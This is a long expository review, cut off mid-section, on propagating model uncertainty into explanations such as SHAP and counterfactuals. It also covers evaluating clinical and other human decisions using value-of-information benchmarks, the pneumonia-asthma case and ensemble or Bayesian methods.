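# Carrying model uncertainty into explanations and human decisions, and evaluating robustness together with decision quality

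## The path from model to explanation to decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods explain why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Uncertainty quantification methods estimate how far that output may be from the truth. Both are relevant when someone has to act on a prediction, such as a loan officer with an application or a doctor with a patient. That person usually sees a number and a list of reasons. These come from the same fitted model, so a fault in the model can affect them both, and the reasons can then seem to confirm a wrong number.

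According to *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, many electronic record systems can already host a custom model and show a risk score for each new arrival in the emergency department, with an explanation beside it. For example, a clinician might see that a patient with pneumonia has a low predicted probability of death, along with a list of the features that raised or lowered the prediction. A history of asthma is among those that lowered it. The clinician then has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home.

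### One error, from the records to the bedside

The asthma entry comes from a real case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk ones and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This pattern was really in the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher.

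The problem starts in the data, because the records cover how asthmatics fared under intensive care, but the decision depends on how they would fare at home.

This fault can arise even when a model fits the data well. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, which sums one curve per feature plus a few pairwise terms, on a dataset of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. Its AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived) was 0.857, the highest of the five methods they compared, but it also reproduced the asthma pattern. Testing on held-out patients could not expose the fault because their hospitals had treated them in the same way.

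The explanation then correctly describes the model, since asthma does lower the score. A clinician who knows the disease may question this, but a tired or junior one may read it as a reason for the low score, feel reassured, and send the patient home.

In the actual project, nobody got that far. The team could read the rule and reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. It dropped the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned, even though their AUC on one dataset was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. That caution looks justified in hindsight, because the later additive model also predicts a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause.

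Caruana and colleagues added error bars to each curve by retraining the model on 100 random resamples of the patients (a procedure called bagging) and plotting one standard deviation either side. These bars show how much a curve depends on which patients happened to be in the sample. But every resample carries the same treatment pattern, so a narrow bar around the asthma effect would not be reassuring.

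### Eight terms

The examples in the table all concern the pneumonia patient or others like them, and they are invented illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | The part of the uncertainty about the outcome that comes from limited data or knowledge about the right model; more data can reduce it | The records hold only six asthmatics over the age of 95, so models trained on different samples disagree about the next one. |
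| Aleatoric uncertainty | The part that comes from randomness in the outcome given the available features; more data of the same kind does not reduce it | Of 100 patients with identical entries, eight die, and further records of the same kind would not reveal which eight. |
| Feature attribution | An explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction | Age adds 4 percentage points to this patient's risk and asthma subtracts 3. |
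| Counterfactual explanation | An explanation that names a change to the input that would change the prediction | With a normal blood urea level, the same patient would have fallen in the low-risk group. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Among patients with a stated risk of 10%, about one in ten dies. |
| Stability | How little an explanation changes under small changes to the input, the model or the random seed | A rerun with a new seed leaves the same three features on top, in the same order. |
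| Robustness | How well a stated property holds up under a stated disturbance | The model loses one point of accuracy when a hospital with older patients adopts it. |
| Decision quality | The expected utility of the actions people take, measured against the true state of the world | Doctors with the display send home fewer patients who later die, and do not fill beds with patients who would have recovered at home. |

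Predictive uncertainty is all the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the model has made its prediction, and it consists of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose discarding an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, and using the level of aleatoric uncertainty to guide the choice between feature attributions and counterfactuals.

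The asthma error does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is epistemic because it comes from a gap in knowledge, but more records from the same hospitals would only reinforce it. Correcting it takes a different kind of data or a doctor's knowledge. A rule that rejects explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high will reject those for rare patients whom the training data barely cover, but it may well accept the explanation for a patient with asthma.

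Good calibration also does not guarantee good decisions. A model that gave every patient in the pneumonia dataset the same risk, 10.86%, would be perfectly calibrated across that dataset but useless for deciding whom to admit. *Explainable machine learning model for predicting cesarean section following induction of labor* evaluates both calibration and decision quality, the latter with a decision curve analysis that compares acting on the model's predictions with treating all women or none.

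### Uncertainty about an explanation, and an explanation of uncertainty

Two ideas with nearly the same name cause a good deal of confusion. Explanation uncertainty is how much an explanation varies over the models, inputs or random draws that could have produced it. An uncertainty attribution explains why the model's prediction is uncertain, by assigning shares of that uncertainty to features. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, draw this line explicitly and work on the first idea. They take $T$ versions of a model, compute an explanation $e_t(x)$ of the same case $x$ from each, and report the mean and the spread:

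$$\bar e(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t(x),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(e_t(x)-\bar e(x)\bigr)^2}$$

In an invented example, five models estimate our patient's risk of death at 8, 9, 8, 7 and 8%. The mean is 8% and the standard deviation is about 0.6 points, so the prediction looks firm. The same five models attribute −4, −3, +1, −5 and +1 points to asthma, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 2.5. The risk estimates are close, but the attributions differ even on whether asthma raises or lowers the risk, with other features making up the difference. A display built from the first model alone would show only "asthma: −4".

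An uncertainty attribution would explain why the predicted risks vary. If the five risks had ranged from 3% to 30%, it might trace most of that range to a missing blood test, which a doctor could then order. The spread in the asthma attribution should instead make the doctor trust the list of reasons less. An uncertainty attribution is also computed from a model, so it has explanation uncertainty of its own.

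A small user study shows where explaining uncertainty helps and where it can mislead. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports that medical experts who saw uncertainty scores still agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where the model was wrong. When the researchers added explanations of the uncertainty, the experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions with low uncertainty and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In that group, the experts whose confidence rose said the explanation matched their own sources of doubt, so this agreement made them trust a wrong answer more. Thirty responses are too few to establish the size of any of these effects, but this last group has the same problem as the asthma patient's case, where nothing on the screen flagged a wrong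 score.

### Four sources, mostly studied one at a time

*A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uncertainty in AI-supported decisions by where it enters: the data, the AI model, the explanation method or the human. This short, preliminary paper reports three of five planned rounds of work, before the planned interviews with outside experts, and Förster and colleagues do not yet claim that the taxonomy is complete. It is still the most convenient taxonomy available because it follows the same path as the error above.

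*Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, gives a clinical example for each source of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from defects such as faulty sensors or training records that underrepresent some patients. It also comes from missing values. Burns, Cushing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supporting long-term condition management* that if regions differ in how often they order a blood test, a model may come to associate a missing result, and so the region, with the outcome.

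Model uncertainty remains even when the data are clean, for instance when developers choose a class of model that does not suit clinical data. Method uncertainty comes from the explanation technique. LIME fits a simple model around one case, and SHAP credits each feature with its average effect over combinations of the others. Both rely on random sampling, so two runs can rank the same patient's features differently. Human uncertainty depends on factors such as training. A clinician reading an explanation for an unfamiliar diagnosis may not know how to interpret it.

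Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, describe aleatoric uncertainty as "data-related", which can be confused with data uncertainty in the four-source scheme. In that scheme, data uncertainty means defects in the data, many of which a hospital can repair by running the missing test or replacing the sensor.

The 2026 paper is a structured literature review of 92 papers. Its searches returned 923 papers, screening cut these to 52, and following citations forward and backward added 40. The main finding is that researchers have largely studied the four sources in isolation, with very little cross-reference. The review also found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty, communicated or not, affects people's trust, reliance and decisions.

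I̶n̶

 weighing that finding, a reader should know how the team searched. It fixed the four sources in advance and wrote a separate search string for each, which favours papers about one source. The string for method uncertainty contained only variants of "fidelity" and "faithful", so its 60 hits, against 241 for data, say little about how much work exists on unstable explanations. On the other side, the team also ran a general search on uncertainty, and its eight annotators could give a paper several labels. They agreed well on a 20% sample (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.814). The finding of isolation is credible as a description of those 92 papers. The exact proportions deserve less weight.

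### Why the links need joint study

Studying the model, the explanation and the decision separately can do harm, because stability at one stage does not guarantee stability at the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same case. In their opening example, a credit model rejects an applicant with high confidence. The first run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top factors, while the second ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. To improve her chances next time, she would ask for a smaller loan after reading the first list but build up her savings after reading the second.

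Across Hwang and colleagues' datasets, explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, so a model's confidence gives some indication of how stable its explanations are. But feature rankings for high-confidence predictions (a probability of at least 90% or at most 10%) also varied, sometimes as much as or more than a randomized baseline. On one large credit dataset, they could vary more than the rankings for uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because a slight fluctuation can reorder features whose attributions are small and similar.

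A single explanation can cover both confident and uncertain predictions. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) examines abductive explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the same predicted class for every case that shares them. Because the guarantee covers only the class, some of these cases may lie far from the decision boundary and others close to it, and a reader cannot tell from the explanation which kind they are looking at.

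A stable explanation does not guarantee a good decision either. The asthma attribution could stay the same across every rerun and resample and still lead to the wrong patient being sent home. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a modest distribution shift towards rare cases where an explanation is wrong can expose a previously invisible error. It also trains several models with similarly low error and finds that SHAP ranks the features differently across them.

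Measuring people's decisions is a better way to tell whether an explanation influenced them than asking whether it helped. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs over 16 trials each. AI advice changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation did not increase the effect. The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their doses.

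### The order of the work

Practitioners first define the decision, including which actions are available, how harmful each mistake would be, and how much the available information could improve a person's choice. Next, they can express the model's uncertainty as probabilities, as prediction sets (lists of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen frequency), or through sets of equally good models. They can then carry that uncertainty into feature attributions and, where useful, attribute the uncertainty itself to features. They need to treat the explanation method's sampling noise separately, because more computation can reduce that noise but not the model's uncertainty. Counterfactuals need their own methods because a recommended change may no longer work once the model changes.

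All of these outputs need to be tested before they are shown to people who will rely on them. People can then be shown confidence values or prediction sets, followed by explanations that include their uncertainty. The last task is to measure robustness and decision quality together. Proposals for common evaluation principles, including the survey by Löfström and colleagues, are relevant to this task.

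## State the decision and calculate what information is worth

An explanation or an error bar helps a clinician only if it can improve what they do, so the first step is to define the decision. A decision task has four parts: the actions open to the person ($A$), the possible states of the world ($S$), a utility $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability of each state before the person looks at the case. Anything they then see, such as the patient's features, a prediction or an explanation, is a signal ($V$). Calculating a signal's value also requires the joint distribution $p(v,s)$, the probability of each signal occurring with each state.

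*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy is worth 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth a constant $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the chance of disease is $p$, a biopsy is worth $p$ on average, so the doctor should order one when $p$ is above $\epsilon$.

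Only the difference in utility between the two actions in each state affects the choice, so it does no harm that waiting has the same utility for sick and healthy patients. For a sick patient, waiting has $1-\epsilon$ less utility than a biopsy, and for a healthy one, a biopsy has $\epsilon$ less utility than waiting. Subtracting 5 from the utility of both actions for sick patients would reflect how bad the disease is without changing the best action or the value of any signal.

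Few doctors could say offhand what waiting is worth, but many can name the risk at which they would start treating. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, imagine a guideline group that wants aggressive treatment for heart attack patients whose 30-day risk of death is above 2%. At exactly 2% the group is indifferent, which means that it values one correct treatment 49 times as much as it minds one needless treatment. A threshold $z$ therefore fixes the exchange rate between the two, and medical researchers use it to calculate a model's net benefit:

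$$\text{net benefit}=P(\text{true positive})-P(\text{false positive})\,\frac{z}{1-z}$$

In the biopsy example with $\epsilon=z$, the doctor's average utility is the net benefit on a different scale. It equals $z+(1-z)\times\text{net benefit}$, so both measures rank models in the same order.

Defining the state can be harder than setting the utilities. For the pneumonia patients, the state is whether they would die if sent home, and the records do not show this for the asthmatics. The calculations below cannot supply this missing information, because they all take $p(v,s)$ as given.

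### The benchmark, the baseline and the value of information

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare people with an imaginary rational agent who knows $p(v,s)$ exactly, updates on each signal by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a\in A}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\mid v}[u(a,s)]\Bigr],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_{a\in A}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}[u(a,s)],\qquad \Delta=R_V-R_\varnothing$$

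The rational benchmark $R_V$ is the best expected utility any agent could reach with the signal. The baseline $R_\varnothing$ is the best expected utility an agent could reach without the signal, by taking the same action every time. The difference $\Delta$ is the value of information.

In their invented example, someone decides each day whether to salt a car park. Leaving it unsalted on a freezing night costs 100, salting it on a night that stays above freezing costs 10, and the other two combinations cost nothing. The forecast low always has a mean of 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5°C.

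| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected payoff without salt | Expected payoff with salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 |
| 3°C | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 |
| 4°C | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 |
| 5°C | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 |
| Average | 7.96% | −7.96 | −9.20 |

Without the forecast, the best policy is never to salt, so the baseline is −7.96. With the forecast, the agent salts when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 degrees and averages −5.69. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27, and all of that value comes from the uncertainty information. A display that showed only the expected low would be worth nothing, because it would show 5°C every night.

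The baseline matters because people can score well on a task without learning anything from the information they are shown. Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times and reported that, with one of them, half of people's decisions earned more than 95% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues calculate that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have averaged 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the optimal payoff in the three scenarios, so the displays had little room to improve decisions.

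People who score below the baseline may have understood the display but acted badly on it. To separate failures to understand from failures to act, Wu and colleagues give people's responses to the rational agent as a signal. If people always say "30%" when the true chance is 60%, the agent learns to read "30%" as 60% and acts on that. The gap between the benchmark and the agent's score, called the calibrated score, measures the information that people never picked up, and the gap between the calibrated score and people's actual score measures the information that they picked up but failed to use.

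Wu and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Kale and colleagues, in which people decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game and estimated how likely the team was to score higher with that player. When converted into decisions, the estimates scored much better after calibration. People had taken in a fair amount of information but had trouble stating it as a probability. The method is less informative about yes-or-no decisions because very different beliefs can lead to the same answer.

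The idea that information has a value in this sense is old. *One if by Land* traces it back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, and 

the same paper, *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), lists later extensions by Lindley, DeGroot and Howard. For the rational agent the value is never negative, because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, the agent can always ignore a signal. People have no such protection. They may misread a recommendation or give it too much weight, and end up worse off than without it.

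### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent

Suppose the doctor already has the patient's features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat Y$. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that adding an explanation $Z$ cannot raise the best score the doctor could reach:

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

The explanation is a fixed function of the features and the prediction, so a rational agent could compute it from them. Any rule for acting on all three therefore has an equivalent rule that uses only the features and the prediction, which means the explanation cannot raise the benchmark. It cannot lower the benchmark either, since the agent can ignore it. By the same reasoning, a rational doctor who has every feature the model uses gains nothing from the prediction.

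Random sampling in SHAP or LIME does not make the explanation more useful for the decision. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes garbling, a random transformation that adds noise to a signal, and notes that it cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem. A noisy explanation is also a garbling, because the random draws are unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that people fall short of the ideal. They are right, and the assumption is reasonable because nobody can look at a radiograph and compute an exact probability of disease. The paper describes two ways an explanation could then help. Some people extract only part of the information in the features, and they may find a list of important features easier to relate to the disease than the raw image. Others hold accurate beliefs but choose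 badly under time pressure, and the explanation may help them judge whether to accept the model's answer. Both ways require some prior knowledge, because a person with no idea how the features or predictions relate to the disease cannot judge an explanation unless it directly states something like the probability that the prediction is correct.

The proof also covers confidence scores, though they might seem to fall under that exception. A score computed from the same features and prediction is also a fixed function of them, and the proof doesn't require $Z$ to explain anything. Even an error bar from 100 resampled models is a function of the features once those models are fixed.

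Confidence scores seem more useful than this because people usually compare them with a label alone. Suppose a model flags two equally common groups of patients, whose chances of disease are 0.3 and 0.9. A biopsy is worth the patient's chance of disease, and waiting is worth 0.5. A doctor who sees only the flag should order a biopsy for everyone, which is worth 0.60 on average. If a score separates the groups, the doctor can wait with the first and biopsy the second, for an average of $(0.5+0.9)/2=0.70$. The score is therefore worth 0.10 to this doctor, but nothing to an ideal colleague who can already distinguish the groups using the features.

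The proof also assumes that the agent knows $p(v,s)$ exactly, and so has no epistemic uncertainty about the chance of disease. Real doctors do not know this distribution. If a score drops when the training data held few similar patients, it depends on those data as well as on the current patient, so doctors could not compute it from the patient's features and the proof no longer applies. The proof also does not apply to an explanation that shows a similar patient from the training set and that patient's outcome. This is a large gap in the result for anyone interested in model uncertainty, but the benchmark can still be used as a ceiling.

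### Three quantities and how to estimate them

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose measuring three quantities in order, starting with the one that needs no participants. In the table, $A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and $B$ and $B_{\neg Z}$ are people's average utilities with and without it.

| Quantity | Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | Cases with known outcomes |
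| Human-complementary value | $R_X-R_{A^H}$ | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | $B-B_{\neg Z}$ | An experiment that randomly assigns the explanation |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from telling cases apart, and it is the same for every explanation. If it is tiny, no explanation is worth testing on that task. The human-complementary value leaves out what people already know. To compare particular explanations, a researcher can calculate $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, the value of the explanation alone, or $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$, the value it adds to people's own decisions.

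Their medical demonstration uses chest radiographs and sets $\epsilon$ at 0.5. Blood tests determined whether each patient had cardiac dysfunction. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. They recommend this comparison with the baseline as a check, but the percentage depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 to every utility would leave the decision unchanged but reduce the 25% to about 1%. Comparing the 0.12 with the cost of obtaining the information, or with the harm of one needless biopsy, avoids this problem.

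The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost no information about the disease. However, these decisions came from a rule-based program that Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied to radiologists' reports. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the text of reports from the same database added information to all five image models they tested, so the program probably discarded much of what the radiologists knew.

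Radiologists may also have information that is not in the model's inputs, in which case $R_X$ calculated from those inputs is too low a ceiling. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest adding people's decisions to the inputs and checking whether the benchmark improves. If it does, the score calculated from both becomes the new ceiling.

Estimating any of these benchmarks from images or text raises a further difficulty. Every radiograph is unique, so a naive calculation sees one outcome per image, treats that outcome as certain and reports a perfect score. Guo, Ustun and Hullman deal with this by coarsening the signals:

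1. They split the cases into two halves at random.
2. They group similar explanations into clusters, and then group similar cases within each combination of explanation cluster and prediction. This keeps the features at least as informative as the explanation.
3. They estimate the chance of each state within each cluster from the first half, and score the resulting decisions on both halves.
4. They try many numbers of clusters and keep the best-scoring version whose scores on the two halves differ by less than a small tolerance, usually 0.01.

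Guo, Wu and colleagues instead train a model to predict the state from the signals, and let the rational agent act on the model's probabilities. This avoids clustering but requires well-calibrated probabilities. Both methods guard against overfitting, but neither would catch the asthma error.

If the benchmark uses clusters, participants who see the original images have information that the rational agent lacks and could in principle beat it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge this problem and recommend showing participants the coarsened signals. Radiologists probably wouldn't agree to work from a cluster of radiographs, so in practice the benchmark will often be an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper limit.

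When nobody can agree on the utilities, one proposal is to repeat the calculation for every possible threshold and report the lowest value. With two actions, the lowest value will often be zero, because few signals would change the decision at a threshold of 0.99. The repeated calculation is more useful for comparing two signals. If one is worth at least as much as the other at every threshold, it is the better signal whatever the utilities are.

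### What the reanalyses found

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the three quantities to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
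| Deceptive reviews | Similar examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment, books | Four types | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four types | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The last two rows give the range of the four estimates.

The complementary values may explain why the tasks' results differed. People were poor at spotting deception unaided, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so the explanations had plenty to add. In the sentiment task, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they made the prediction after the results were known, and one type of explanation for the book reviews had complementary value but raised accuracy by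 only 0.01. A meta-analysis they cite found no significant improvement from explanations on average, so near-zero effects are not unusual.

Highlighting ten words at random cannot add information about a review that the reader already has in full, yet it came with a gain of 0.07, and the interval overlaps the one for real heatmaps. Most of the 0.10 gain from real heatmaps may therefore have little to do with which words they highlight. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A study that compared real heatmaps only with no heatmap would have missed the gain seen with random ones.

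A demonstration on auditing models is weaker evidence about people because no people took part. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and the task was to tell which of the two had written a piece of text. The explanations listed the one to five most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, described these patterns in words and also stood in for the human auditors. Its accuracy rose by 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five, while the theoretic value stopped growing after three.

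They read this as a sign that the auditor failed to extract all the available information. The comparison has another weakness, because only the printed prompt with features casts the model as a security analyst. That wording could explain part of the gains over no explanation, but it cannot account for the rise from one feature to five.

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether complementary value predicts how much people improve. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. One model had more complementary information because it used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them.

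That model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other, and the intervals overlap. The explanation made a larger difference. When the display also highlighted the features that gave the first model information people lacked, errors fell by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 with ordinary SHAP values and 5.96 with no explanation. With the second model, the same highlighting reduced errors by only 5.31 points. This supports designing explanations around what people do not know, but the researchers had built the missing knowledge into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

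### When epistemic uncertainty changes a decision

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to act at once. Two of the flagged patients show why, and when it does matter. Waiting is again worth 0.5. The doctor knows that one patient's chance of disease is 0.6. The other patient is equally likely to belong to the group with a chance of 0.3 or the group with a chance of 0.9. A free test can reveal which group the second patient belongs to, but not whether the patient is ill.

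| | Known chance of 0.6 | Even mix of 0.3 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy now | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best action after the free test | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Value of the test | 0 | 0.10 |

Both patients should have an immediate biopsy if there is no time for the test. If there is time, the test is useless for the first patient, but if it shows that the second patient's chance is 0.3, it would spare them a biopsy that is probably needless.

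*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) builds on this idea with a general definition of uncertainty as the expected loss from taking the best available action. This equals the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss, so the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss.

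In the example, a doctor who knew exactly who was ill would average 0.80 for either patient, so both decisions currently fall short by 0.20. The test removes none of this shortfall for the first patient and half of it for the second. Bickford Smith and colleagues would prefer to drop the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" because researchers use them for several different quantities. Their criticism is fair, but the terms are still useful when someone states which decision and which new data they mean.

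Epistemic uncertainty has no effect on the decision when every plausible chance lies on the same side of the threshold. If the second patient's chance were either 0.55 or 0.65, the test would be worth nothing, although an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty would still be above zero. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about statins, which doctors typically prescribe when a patient's 10-year cardiovascular risk is above 10%. An uncertainty interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because all of it is above that threshold, while a narrower one from 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes risks on both sides.

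Real models can disagree about which side of a decision threshold a patient falls on. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 100 models of ovarian cancer risk, each fitted to a different random sample from the same population. With 400 patients per sample and surgery recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 6% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend surgery for a new patient. With 10,000 patients per sample, this fell to 1%. Calibration and discrimination across the population changed little, so neither would have revealed the disagreement.

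Sadatsafavi and colleagues put a value on this kind of uncertainty. They refit a risk model on many random resamples of the patients and treat each refit as a possible version of the correct model. For each version, they calculate the net benefit of acting on the correct risks. They average the results and subtract the best net benefit achievable now by using the proposed model, treating everyone or treating no one. For 1,000 heart attack patients and a threshold of 2%, the proposed model gained 0.0006 in net benefit over using no model, and the correct one would gain 0.0011. The difference of 0.0005 is equivalent to five more correct treatments per 10,000 patients, with no additional unnecessary ones.

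A research team can collect more data but can't obtain the correct model itself, so *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development* (2024) calculates the expected gain from an additional sample of a given size. The team can compare that gain with the cost of recruiting the patients.

### Deferral and aversion to ambiguity

A doctor who is unsure can often refer the patient to someone else, and a decision task can treat this deferral as another action with its own penalty. Suppose a specialist can tell which group a flagged patient belongs to, and a referral lowers the value by 0.04. Referring the patient with the mixed chance is then worth $0.70-0.04=0.66$, which beats an immediate biopsy at 0.60. The specialist can add no information about the patient with a known chance of 0.6, so that referral is worth only $0.60-0.04=0.56$.

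The model gives each of these patients a 60% chance of disease, so a rule that defers whenever a prediction is uncertain would treat them alike. A better rule would base deferral on whether the other person has information that could change the action. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide which cases to hand over.

Handing a case to a person can also lose information. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on detecting deepfake videos and found that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, while people's own decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions before deciding, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so much of the information in the predictions was lost. Combining both judgements might work best, because people did seem to use some information that the predictions lacked.

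The calculations so far treat a known chance of 0.6 and an even mix of 0.3 and 0.9 as equally good grounds for an immediate biopsy. Many people would prefer the known chance, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Someone who judges each action by its worst case would value the biopsy at 0.3 for the second patient and choose to wait. If the mix really is even, waiting lowers the average value by 0.10.

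Bickford Smith and colleagues mention minimax, which minimises the worst-case risk, as an alternative to expected loss. The cautious choice depends on how the worst case is defined. Maximising the lowest possible utility favours waiting, but minimising the largest regret favours the biopsy. Regret is the loss compared with the best action for the patient's true group, and it is at most 0.2 for a biopsy and 0.4 for waiting. The free test removes all the regret but leaves the lowest possible utility at 0.5, so someone who looks only at that utility has no reason to run it.

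The case for caution is stronger when the equal weights on the two risks are a guess. A model trained on the pneumonia records might put nearly all the weight on a low risk for asthmatics, and a doctor who distrusts those weights has good reason to consider the high risk too. But a pure worst-case rule can lead the doctor to ignore a free test, so expected utility with a range of plausible weights seems a better starting point.

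## Estimate the model's uncertainty

A single fitted model gives only one risk per patient, not a range of plausible risks. To estimate that range, some of the methods below produce many models that fit the data, while conformal prediction adds a margin of error to one model's output. Measuring how much explanations vary across plausible models requires more than one model.

| Method | Output | Cost | Main assumption | Many models to explain? |
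|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior by sampling | Random draws of the model's parameters | Highest, often impractical for large networks | The prior and the type of model are right | Yes |
| Laplace approximation | A bell-shaped distribution around the fitted parameters | One training run plus a curvature calculation | Plausible models lie close to the fitted one | Yes, but all near the fitted one |
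| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks, often three to ten | One training run per network | Different random starts reach the range of models the data allow | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off | One training run plus, typically, 20 predictions per case | Switching parts off imitates uncertainty about the parameters | Yes, but closely related |
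| Conformal prediction | A set of classes, or an interval, with a chosen average coverage | Some held-out cases and very little computation | Held-out and new cases are exchangeable | No |
| Set of equally good models | Every model within a stated tolerance, or a sample of them | Low for linear models, high for networks | The error measure and tolerance capture what makes a model acceptable | Yes |

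### Methods that produce many models

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ and updates it with the data $D$. The result is the posterior, and a prediction averages over it:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),\qquad p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples parameter values one after another, and their distribution approaches the posterior as the run gets longer. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that sampling gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates than Bayesian approximations that need less computation, including Laplace. The computation required makes sampling difficult to use, especially for models of images or text.

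The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where the curvature $H$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. With one parameter, $H = 100$ gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and $H = 4$ gives 0.5.

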